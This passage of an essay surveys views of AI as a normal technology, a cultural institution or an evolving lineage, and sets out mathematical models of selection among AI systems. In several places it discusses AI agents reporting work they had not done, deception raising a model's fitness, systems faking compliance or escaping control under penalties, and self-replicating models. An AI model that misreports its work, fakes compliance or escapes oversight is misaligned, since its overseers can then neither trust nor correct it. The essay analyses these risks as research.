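Ezra Klein devoted an October 2026 episode of his podcast, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, to whether AI is a new species or something "more normal than that". His guest, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, regards AI as a powerful tool. Other writers compare large models to institutions such as markets and libraries, and the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could come to evolve as one. These views all challenge the idea that AI stands apart from humanity, but each is compatible with some of the dangers described so far.

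### AI as normal technology

The main statement of the tool view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to treating AI as something like "a separate species", and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't imply small effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it doesn't mean predictable.

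Narayanan and Kapoor offer the view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. A reader can accept one of these without the others. For example, the recommendation does not support the prediction, because people may fail to control a tool they should control.

The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, because each step can only go so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years because doctors have to wait to see how the drugs affect patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to notice problems and adapt.

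This is the view's best argument. It still holds now that AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, because the forecast is about how fast society changes, not how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that people who accepted their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not a good reason to reject the view.

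Adoption is a better test. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, grants that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that people in his own field have had to adapt first. Software has unusually few barriers to adoption, since a programmer can try a new tool right away and test the code within minutes. If hospitals and courts changed as quickly, that would cast serious doubt on the forecast.

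Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes how Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently. But it settled on hypotheses too early, rarely went back when a method failed and overrated its own work. The papers' original authors scored its two attempts at two and one out of six.

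Kapoor was testing a claim he had already made, but other groups have found much the same. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None met all the conditions set by scientists, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents had not done or numbers that contradicted the evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that the agents' best invention achieved 15% of the gains of a training method devised by people. OpenAI's figures are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the systems that run trained models.

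These results matter because Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research. This exception is the weakest point of the view, because many of the people the view is meant to answer expect such a discontinuity. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even 20% is a lot to leave out of a forecast. Narayanan replies that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

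The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. If it did, it could also do much of the planning and retraining that now slow adoption. But however able AI became, doctors would still need five years to see a drug's five-year effects, so some limits would remain.

Slow adoption also protects people only from technology that spreads by being adopted. A computer worm spreads without anyone choosing to use it, and so would an AI system that copied itself onto other people's machines. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever its source. That may be good advice, but defences against a self-copying system couldn't count on the decades of slow adoption that the rest of their argument relies on.

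### AI as a cultural and social technology

*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, *Science*, 2025) compares large models with markets, bureaucracies and libraries, all of which organise what many people know. If frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner who has heard nothing about the frost buys less. A census turns a household into a few numbers, which officials can use to plan schools without meeting the children.

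Such summaries leave out nearly everything about the people concerned. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares the summaries to a "lossy JPG", an image file that saves space by discarding detail. A language model condenses a vast amount of human writing in a similar way, and its users draw on the knowledge of people they will never meet.

The comparison explains things about language models that would be puzzling in a new species. A model can discuss childbirth and bankruptcy without having gone through either because people have written about both, and it says "I" because people use the word in their writing. Nugen's objection to biological language also doesn't apply to this comparison.

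Its best feature is showing how AI could do harm without wanting anything. Market competition can close a town's only factory even if no buyer or seller wants to harm the town. Farrell has also written with Abraham Newman about "weaponized interdependence", in which a government uses a central network to coerce others, as the United States has used the SWIFT banking system. If most companies in a country relied on two or three foreign models, the governments that could cut them off would have similar power. A regulator who watched only for AI systems that rebel would miss both dangers.

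In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) describe AI as one more human institution. They criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

The comparison fits question-answering models better than it fits AI agents, which have taken actions that a library cannot, such as breaking into computers. Farrell could reply that bureaucracies and companies also act, and sometimes break the law. That would defend the comparison but remove much of the reassurance people might draw from it, since a company can pursue its own goals, resist being closed down and defeat its rivals.

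Changes in training are also weakening the claim that language models summarise human knowledge. The models now learn partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as AlphaZero learned chess. They may learn things this way that nobody has written down.

### Why dependence does not make one individual

The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that looked for an alternative to AI as either master or servant. The researchers considered symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life. People would then survive as parts of something larger rather than being displaced by AI.

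According to Rainey, this would require Lewontin's conditions to hold for the composite of a human and an AI system. Composites would have to differ from one another and produce new composites that resembled them, and the differences would have to affect how many new composites each one produced.

Dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions. Billions of people would go hungry without wheat, and cultivated wheat needs farmers to sow it. But children don't inherit their parents' wheat along with their genes, and grain from any farm could feed them. Selection therefore acts on people and on wheat separately. Rainey similarly argues that gut bacteria would evolve as a unit with their hosts if babies got them all from their mothers and picked up no others later.

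Human-AI composites lack the shared descent that produced the cell with a nucleus. That cell's ancestors were two free-living microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (*PNAS*, 2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg write that their relationship was probably loose at first, and possibly hostile. Each could still reproduce without the other. Then the bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, which passed bacteria on to its daughters when it divided. A bacterium that killed its host now died too, while one that helped its host shared in the host's success. Over many generations the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. Their complete dependence on each other resulted from shared descent and could not have replaced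 it.

Shared descent can also begin with outside help. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* includes an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in colour, one green and one red, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 and started two new communities from each of the others, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells took over completely after 35 rounds, but when they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture lasted. Selection among communities outweighed selection among cells, although no community could have reproduced without the experimenters.

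Rainey calls such an arrangement a scaffold, and thinks that laws or customs could provide one for people. For example, a law could require everyone to own an AI device and to copy its contents, shaped by years of use, onto a device for each child. Selection could then act on the pairs of people and devices without anyone altering human DNA or building a device that could reproduce by itself. Rainey expects people to become more dependent on their devices as a result.

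### Rainey's three routes

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways in which AI might become part of human evolution.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | How does a child come to have it? | Could composites evolve as units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI | No, it persists and developers update it | By joining a system that others already use | No, because composites have no offspring |
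| Replicating AI in symbiosis | Yes, as an independent lineage | Through a stable partnership between the two lineages | Yes, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Inherited AI | Only when people copy it for their children | From its parents, by a fixed rule | Yes |

If everyone came to rely on one AI system, whether or not it ran in one place, for medicine, work and finding a partner, the system would affect who had children. Over time, selection might favour people who got on well with it. But each child would join the same system, much as she joins the electricity grid, so there would be no families of human-AI composites for selection to act on. Rainey thinks a rule that let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system would come closer, but even then the composite would not reproduce.

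He places current language models in this group because they improve through retraining and have no offspring in the ordinary Darwinian sense. This description fits a company's chatbot better than open-weights models, whose fine-tuned versions already form branching lines of descent.

On this route, replicating AI would start out as a separate lineage, contrary to the tool view. People and AI would then have to become partners, as the two microbes did. They could come into conflict, because an AI lineage that could easily move to new users would suffer less from harming its present ones. Living partners limit such conflict by punishing cheats or choosing other partners, and Rainey expects humans and AI to need similar methods.

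Inherited AI is Rainey's clearest candidate for a new kind of individual. He points out that parents already hand down phones, subscriptions and settings, although this is still ordinary cultural transmission. Parents can also hand down a hammer, and he accepts that hammers and people have influenced each other's development. He thinks AI differs because it learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could become dependent on each other much faster.

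That would speed up learning, but not selection through human births. Suppose that 1% of mothers have a kind of AI system that helps them raise 10% more children than other mothers, and that every child inherits a copy from its mother, as with mitochondria. The system would need about 48 generations, well over a thousand years, to reach half the population. Developers now replace their models within months. The weakest point of Rainey's proposal as a forecast is that parents would have to keep handing down the old system, or at least whatever made it distinctive, while better ones were on sale. If children bought the best one available instead, the link between composite parents and composite children would break.

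Businesses could evolve faster. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI system contained all of a company's routines, knowledge and methods of training staff. Someone could copy the system to a new site, where it would recruit new people and run a similar company. Competition might then favour the business-AI composites that copied themselves most reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system. But the employees would be replaceable and their children would not inherit their jobs, so the result looks more like an institution that has acquired a lineage than a merger of humans and AI.

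### Who would be the nucleus?

Rainey and Hochberg suggest that in the extreme case AI might become the composite's information centre, with humans supplying energy, bodies and reproduction. People would then be in the position of the mitochondrion. They also note that the comparison is limited because people made AI, whereas neither microbe made the other.

Rainey's 2026 paper argues that this would not protect people. Tumours that spread between dogs began as a dog's own cells but became a separate lineage that harms dogs. If selection acted on human-AI composites, it would favour whatever arrangement left the most descendants, regardless of which part had made the other. A press release from idw, a German science news service, says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms. A more stable composite would do little to compensate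 people who had lost control of their own lives.

Rainey seems to have become more cautious about how likely human-AI transitions are. In 2023 he called them "imminently realizable". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his latest paper sets out the conditions for recognising such a transition but does not predict one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a composite would need further organisation to count as a single mind. It could therefore evolve as one individual without being the single decision-maker that the rival-agent description requires.

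### Symbiosis without inheritance

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, also uses the language of symbiosis and major transitions. It argues that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. People would have to learn to direct, govern and live within these societies.

This is a claim about how intelligence is organised, and it could be true even if no composite ever had offspring. An orchestra can play a symphony that no single musician could, but it doesn't reproduce. Rainey's claim is about descent and doesn't require the composite to be especially clever, since even the first cells with mitochondria had no brains.

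The two claims therefore have to be tested differently. To test the essay's claim, researchers could compare groups of agents and people with the best single model on the same tasks. To test Rainey's, they would have to follow composites over several generations and check whether new ones resembled their parents. A team of agents that a company assembles for a week and then disbands could do very well by the essay's standard without leaving any descendants.

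## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution, why Hendrycks's paper contained no model. His post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, said that economics and evolutionary biology have many models, and that someone who puts the chance of doom above 80% ought to have one. Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's pay to results so that the worker gains by doing what the employer wants. An AI system that did no useful work would lose its funding, which is also a form of selection.

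Cowen also issued a wider challenge on a podcast, asking for a mathematical model of the risk from AI. One reader offered a preliminary model in *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this model, alignment rises at first, then falls quickly once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader thought the model too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen agreed.

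Researchers published fuller models in 2026. These models show what would follow from stated assumptions, which makes it easier to see which assumptions the argument depends on. None is fitted to data about real AI systems.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks had in fact cited one formula, the Price equation for the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, which George Price devised in the early 1970s:

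Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait and z̄ is its average in the population. A variant's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average change in the trait from parent to successor, with each parent weighted by the number of successors it leaves.

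Suppose two variants of an AI assistant are equally common. One has a fitness of 1.2 and misleads users in 30% of cases, and the other has a fitness of 1.0 and misleads them in 10%, so the average is 20%. After one round of copying, the more misleading variant makes up 1.2/2.2 of the population, or about 54.5%, and the average rises to about 20.9%. If developers also redesign every successor to mislead users 2 percentage points less often than its parent, the selection term is still about +0.9 points, but the transmission term is −2, and the average falls from 20% to about 18.9%.

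Hendrycks and his critics disagree about both terms. Hendrycks expects the selection term to be positive, because deceptive systems spread, and large enough to outweigh developers' corrections. Boudry and Friederich, who think AI systems are bred, expect developers to correct the trait and also to stop copying the most deceptive systems, which would make the selection term negative. If the two fitness values in the example were swapped, selection alone would lower the average to about 19.1%.

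Selection alone could not raise the average above 30%, because copying creates no new variants. A higher average would have to come from the transmission term, for instance if developers trained successors on the approval of users who hadn't noticed that the assistant was misleading them. A positive covariance also doesn't show that a trait causes success, since the misleading variant might spread only because it is cheaper to run.

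The Price equation can't settle the dispute, because it is true whichever side is right. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls it "simply the definition of change in mean value", rearranged. He also uses it to derive a mathematical form shared by natural selection, the updating of beliefs in light of evidence, and the algorithms that train neural networks. An ordinary training run therefore fits the equation as well as a population of feral AI systems would, so Hendrycks's appeal to it does little to support his conclusion. The equation is more useful for measuring change. A company that recorded how much each version of its assistant was used, and how often each version misled people, could calculate both of the equation's terms and see which was larger.

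When the trait is fitness and every successor is an exact copy, the transmission term is zero. Average fitness then rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, it would rise from 1.1 to about 1.109. This increase is not guaranteed if successors differ from their parents, and AI systems might design successors very different from themselves.

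### Systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), by Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it, and its descendants might never return to the old design. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no program appears twice.

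People control fitness in this model because they decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, but they don't control what a program designs. Boudry and Friederich's breeders therefore keep full control over which systems reproduce but lose control over variation. Cowen's first assumption also fits the model easily, since people can give the most computing power to the systems that please them.

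A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the factor by which its descendants multiply per generation, averaged over many generations. Suppose program A gets enough computing power for two successors, but each of its descendants gets enough for only one. Program B gets enough for one successor, and each of its descendants gets enough for 1.5 on average. After ten generations, A has two living descendants and B has about 38. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, although A was fitter at the start. Over many generations, selection acts on how well a system's line designs successors, which a test of the system's own performance may not measure.

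Harris proves that a descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects the best that its line can do. Most branches fall short of that. Any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

Fitness falls forever if each program can design only one successor and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, because there are no alternatives to select from. This case is extreme, but it shows that evolution does not necessarily improve AI systems by the standard people use to select them.

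Harris then adds two conditions that rule this out. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have some minimum chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which produces only further copies of itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach, because once a good design appears, its locked copies keep multiplying at the full rate and outgrow everything less fit. A weaker condition, in which every program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees very little. If η is 10% and the highest possible fitness is 2, the population's long-run growth factor is guaranteed only to be at least 0.2.

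The locking condition is fairly realistic, since developers can store a model's weights and run exact copies later. But the fittest system isn't necessarily the best one for people. Harris shows that if the expected benefit to people varies smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, it settles at the level associated with the highest fitness, which could be low. This result no longer holds if a single bad program could do unlimited harm, because even a vanishingly small share of bad programs could then do enough harm to change the outcome.

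The result about deception follows from the same theorem. Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under these assumptions, selection pushes both traits to their maximum. For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 3 and deception up to 1. A fully capable, honest program has a fitness of 3, and an equally capable but deceptive one has 4. If they start out equally common and pass on their traits unchanged, the deceptive one is about 18 times as common after ten generations.

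The programs in this model don't need to have desires. Boudry objected that fooling people doesn't affect whether a language model is copied, and Harris's result holds only if it does. The result also depends on deception and capability being independent. If deceptive programs were worse at designing successors, or if evaluators caught them so often that deception reduced their fitness, selection could remove the trait. The theorem describes only the eventual outcome. If deception added 0.01 to fitness instead of 1, the deceptive program would need about 860 generations to become 18 times as common, and developers would have many chances to intervene.

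This model describes an evolving lineage under human selection. It includes no rival agents, and Harris thinks attributing intentions to the programs would be unhelpful here. It also leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and any ability to change strategy in response to people's actions. A tree cannot show merging or borrowed code, so it would poorly represent a family such as Llama, whose branches often rejoin.

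### Risks that every copy shares

Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao start from the fact that copies of the same AI model can all fail together. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example of why this matters. Each copy of an agent must either finish a task or obey a rule that interferes with the task. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, the same choice is rewarded for every copy, and only copies that made that choice leave successors.

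A copy that always finishes the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the rule matters. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule, even though its average copy succeeds only 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two successors, this lineage's long-run growth is about 21% per generation, compared with about 16% for a lineage with a 90:10 split and zero for one with an even split.

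The advantage of mixing comes entirely from the shared risk. If selection acted on each copy separately, 80% of the task-only copies would succeed in every generation, and their lineage would outgrow the mixed one. Real AI systems fall between these two cases, because customers judge individual conversations but a company can withdraw a model everywhere on the same day.

Brennan and colleagues also compare ways for an agent to choose between completing a task and following a rule. An agent that gives each a fixed weight will almost always break the rule if the task becomes valuable enough, provided the task has some weight. An agent that learns from what people reward can end up with the balance they want, but later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo this. If the agent remembers all its experience equally, doubling its experience with people about doubles the amount of later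 training needed to reverse what it learned. Brennan and colleagues call this learning from people "socialization", though the same process would teach an agent to cheat if its environment rewarded cheating.

### How quickly could a lineage adapt?

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, also by Lo and Zhao, uses the same kind of lineage to compare the speeds of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change. In its main numerical case, one of two possible actions used to succeed in 40% of generations and now succeeds in 60%. The best lineage would therefore raise the share of its copies choosing that action from 40% to 60%. At the start, only one copy in 10,000 belongs to a line in which 60% already choose it.

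The paper measures how badly adapted the population is by its "growth regret", the growth it loses in each generation compared with a perfectly adapted one:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the probability that the action succeeds and f is the share of copies that choose it. When p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the regret is about 0.081, so the population grows about 8% less per generation than it could. When f is close to p, halving the gap between them cuts the regret to about a quarter.

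| Process | How the population improves | Generations needed to remove 99% of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The few well-adapted copies outgrow the rest | About 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other copies also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and pass this on | About 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also try one new variant per generation before learning, which closes up to half of the remaining gap | About 6 |

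If a generation took three months, these times would be about 36 years, five and a half years and a year and a half.

The differences follow from the theorems. Darwinian change is slow when the better behaviour is rare. Here, making it a hundred times rarer would add about 57 generations, and if no copy had it, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. Populations that learn don't have this problem, since even the badly adapted copies improve. But the ranking in the table is guaranteed in the long run only if learning closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closes 1%, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, more than selection alone, because slow learning makes the two lines more alike and so weakens the advantage that lets the better one spread.

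Trying more variants per generation brings diminishing returns. Trying five instead of one reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, but trying twenty reduces it only to about 3.7. An agent that cared only about speed would still try as many as it could, while one that had to limit its use of resources would stop adding variants at some point, and sooner on hard problems, where each attempt achieves less.

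These results support Müller and colleagues' claim that AI systems could evolve much faster than living things, and they are evidence against assuming that harmful change must take thousands of generations. However, the model makes search and learning easier than they often are in practice. Every variant moves in the right direction, and an evaluator always picks the best one, whereas many real attempts to improve a program make it worse. The population also has to adjust only one existing behaviour, and evolving a new drive for self-preservation might be much harder.

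Fast adaptation also doesn't correct an evaluator's mistake. Suppose the evaluator gives the highest score for choosing an action 50% of the time, when the best rate is 60%. The agents approach 50% just as quickly as they would have approached 60%, and their scores keep improving, but about a quarter of the original regret remains. Trying more variants gets them to 50% sooner without removing that regret. Selection would eventually correct the mistake, because the rare copies that choose the action 60% of the time multiply about 2% faster per generation, but they would need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population.

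The "best" behaviour here is whatever makes the lineage grow, so this correction helps people only if the environment rewards what people want. The model describes an evolving lineage that has gained some control over its own variation. An agent's only decision is how much to search, so it can't bargain with people or resist them. The speed of learning and the reach of each variant never change, so the model also leaves out the feedback in which better systems become better at improving themselves. Many people worry most about this feedback, which could make the real process much faster.

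### When selection favours helping people

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) quote that passage and ask when it would be true. Their model has two populations, and each affects the other's growth. An "aligned" AI instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on copying itself. With probability p in each generation, a shock such as a fault in shared weights hits every instance in a lineage at once. People then help an aligned instance recover with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help.

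If s is 50%, people help aligned and self-directed systems equally, and selection does not favour alignment, however much AI depends on people. Aligned systems may make people richer and better able to look after AI, but self-directed systems also benefit from this without contributing to it. Butler's argument therefore has a gap, because dependence leads to kindness only if people treat kind machines better than unkind ones.

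If people direct their help more accurately than that but give no rewards in normal times, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where *a* is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it. (A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.) The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The rest is what the lineage can get without paying for the insurance, either because people help the wrong instances or because it can repair itself.

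Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people direct their help perfectly and lineages cannot repair themselves, selection favours 20% aligned behaviour. That figure falls to about 15% if people direct help with 95% accuracy, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 85.5%. Even with perfect accuracy, it is zero once a lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can repair it.

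Rewards in normal times make a much larger difference. In the same example, with 95% accuracy, a bonus worth just over 11% of an instance's normal resources would be enough for selection to favour complete alignment, because alignment would then bring a benefit in every generation, not only after a disaster. This supports Cowen's first point, since customers who keep paying for systems that serve them well provide such a reward. But the service they reward has to be real, and Harris's model describes what happens if they reward a convincing imitation.

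Partial alignment may also not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. In the simplest version, if one self-directed instance does as much harm as one aligned instance does good, at least half of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive in the long run. In the example with perfect accuracy, a lineage that could repair itself a tenth as well as people could repair it would be only about 10% aligned. If such systems could also outgrow the human population without help, the number of people would fall towards zero.

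In this model, AI systems that couldn't repair themselves at all would not wipe people out. As the human population shrank, people would be less able to restore AI after each shock, so the AI population would shrink too and the pressure on people would ease. The danger lies in the move to self-repair, which may be abrupt. When lineages can put resources into either helping people or repairing themselves, selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore take the favoured level of alignment straight to zero. Growth in the number of AI systems could have the same effect more gradually, by spreading a fixed amount of human help more thinly.

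These figures assume that instances of a lineage choose independently, so some can be aligned while others are not. If they all made the same choice in each generation, selection would favour either complete alignment or none. In the example with perfect accuracy, self-repair at about 0.6% of people's capacity would then be enough to end alignment, compared with about 20% when instances choose independently. The threshold therefore differs more than thirtyfold depending on whether the instances count as one AI or many.

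### Penalties and what happens after them

Lo and Zhao also consider direct human control, in which people cut the reproduction of any system they judge to be self-directed. Systems can respond by ignoring people and accepting the penalty, by complying, by faking compliance, or by copying themselves where people can't stop them. The table shows each type's growth as a share of an unpenalised, self-directed system's growth. Complying reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that don't fake or escape.

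| Penalty | Ignoring people | Complying | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Complying is the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding. Evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake, so under a stronger penalty a reliable fake does better than honest work. This result makes Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control more precise. If evaluators never punished honest systems by mistake, even the harshest penalty would favour compliance, as long as faking and escaping were more burdensome than complying.

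Once control ends, the alignment it produced lasts only if something else still favours it. Suppose fully aligned systems leave 5% fewer descendants per generation than self-directed ones, shocks are rare, people give aligned systems no special help, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. After those 50 generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would have fallen to about 8% of its initial value. If people instead kept directing help or rewards to aligned systems accurately enough, the population would settle at whatever level of alignment those incentives supported.

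People might stop checking AI systems, because checking takes resources and everyone benefits when someone else does it. Lo and Zhao assume in their model that people inherit a tendency to check or not to check. If the benefits are fully shared, those who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. The assumption about inheritance is the least convincing part of the model. Free riding is a real problem, but societies usually deal with it through taxes, fees and laws, which can change much faster than inherited tendencies.

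Of the 2026 models, this one comes closest to the species description, because it has two populations that may help each other, compete or die out. It also contains competing lineages within the AI population. It has no rival agents in the sense of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player anticipates what the other will do. Compliance becomes more common because compliant lineages leave more copies, not because instances foresee a penalty. The model therefore doesn't meet Cowen's second request, because a contract works by changing what a worker chooses to do. It also leaves out the companies that build and deploy AI, and it assumes the effects of AI on human population growth instead of deriving them from jobs, food or conflict.

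Nobody has measured most of the quantities that decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal resources raised the share to 36.4%. With no reward but more frequent shocks, alignment that took fewer resources, more accurate help and a lower requirement for survival, the share was 99.7%. They warn that none of these figures is a probability that people and AI will coexist.

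## Laboratory experiments on copying, inheritance and selection

Mathematical models can show what selection would do to AI systems under given assumptions, but not whether software evolves in practice. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s, first with tiny programs that copied themselves and more recently with language models.

### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. The memory held about 60,000 instructions. Once it was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, usually the oldest, though errors moved a program up the deletion queue.

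Ray also made copying slightly unreliable. One bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the first program's copies contained an error. Nearly all such errors would be fatal in an ordinary programming language, and this problem had made von Neumann's machine so hard to evolve. Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions that tolerated small changes.

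Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traces one of them to a single flipped bit, which made a marker in the middle of the program look like the marker at its end. The program measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the part that did the copying. Such an offspring could not reproduce on its own, but programs in Tierra could run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the parasite used a neighbour's copying instructions.

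Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved a way round it. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite tried to use their code, they captured its processor time and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites extinct. Some of their descendants could reproduce only beside similar programs, with which they passed control back and forth. Cheats of 27 instructions soon appeared between these neighbours and intercepted control as it passed. According to the University of Delaware magazine *Messenger*, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original.

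Tierra met all three of Lewontin's conditions. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones to copy, although Ray set the rules, including whether large or small programs got more processor time. Tierra was an ecosystem scenario run in isolation, and it produced selfish traits in programs far too simple to want anything. However, Ray's first program had no function except reproduction, so Tierra can't show how quickly such traits would spread among AI systems that also have to do useful work.

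### Why copying alone is not evolution

Ray noted that the computer viruses and worms of the time copied themselves but did not evolve. Tests in 2025 and 2026, which Müller and colleagues cite as a warning, found that AI models can copy themselves too. However, selection cannot act on exact copies, because there are no differences between them.

If two different models copied themselves exactly, the one that copied faster would become more common, but selection would end when the slower one disappeared. To keep evolving, models would need a steady source of new variants that could still reproduce.

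### A language model that rebuilds itself

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) followed von Neumann's scheme and had each generation of a language model train the next from scratch. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the model writes out a text that serves as its genome. This text is both the program that builds and trains a new model and the data the new model trains on, so the new model learns to write out the same text and can repeat the cycle. A model picks each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes copying mistakes, which are the mutations.

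The models had help from a sandboxed environment, which Hintze calls "the box". It ran the program, carried out the training and sampled the new model's output. It applied the same rules to every model and never inspected or edited a genome. It also kept each model from accessing its parent's files, so a model could inherit from its parent only through the text.

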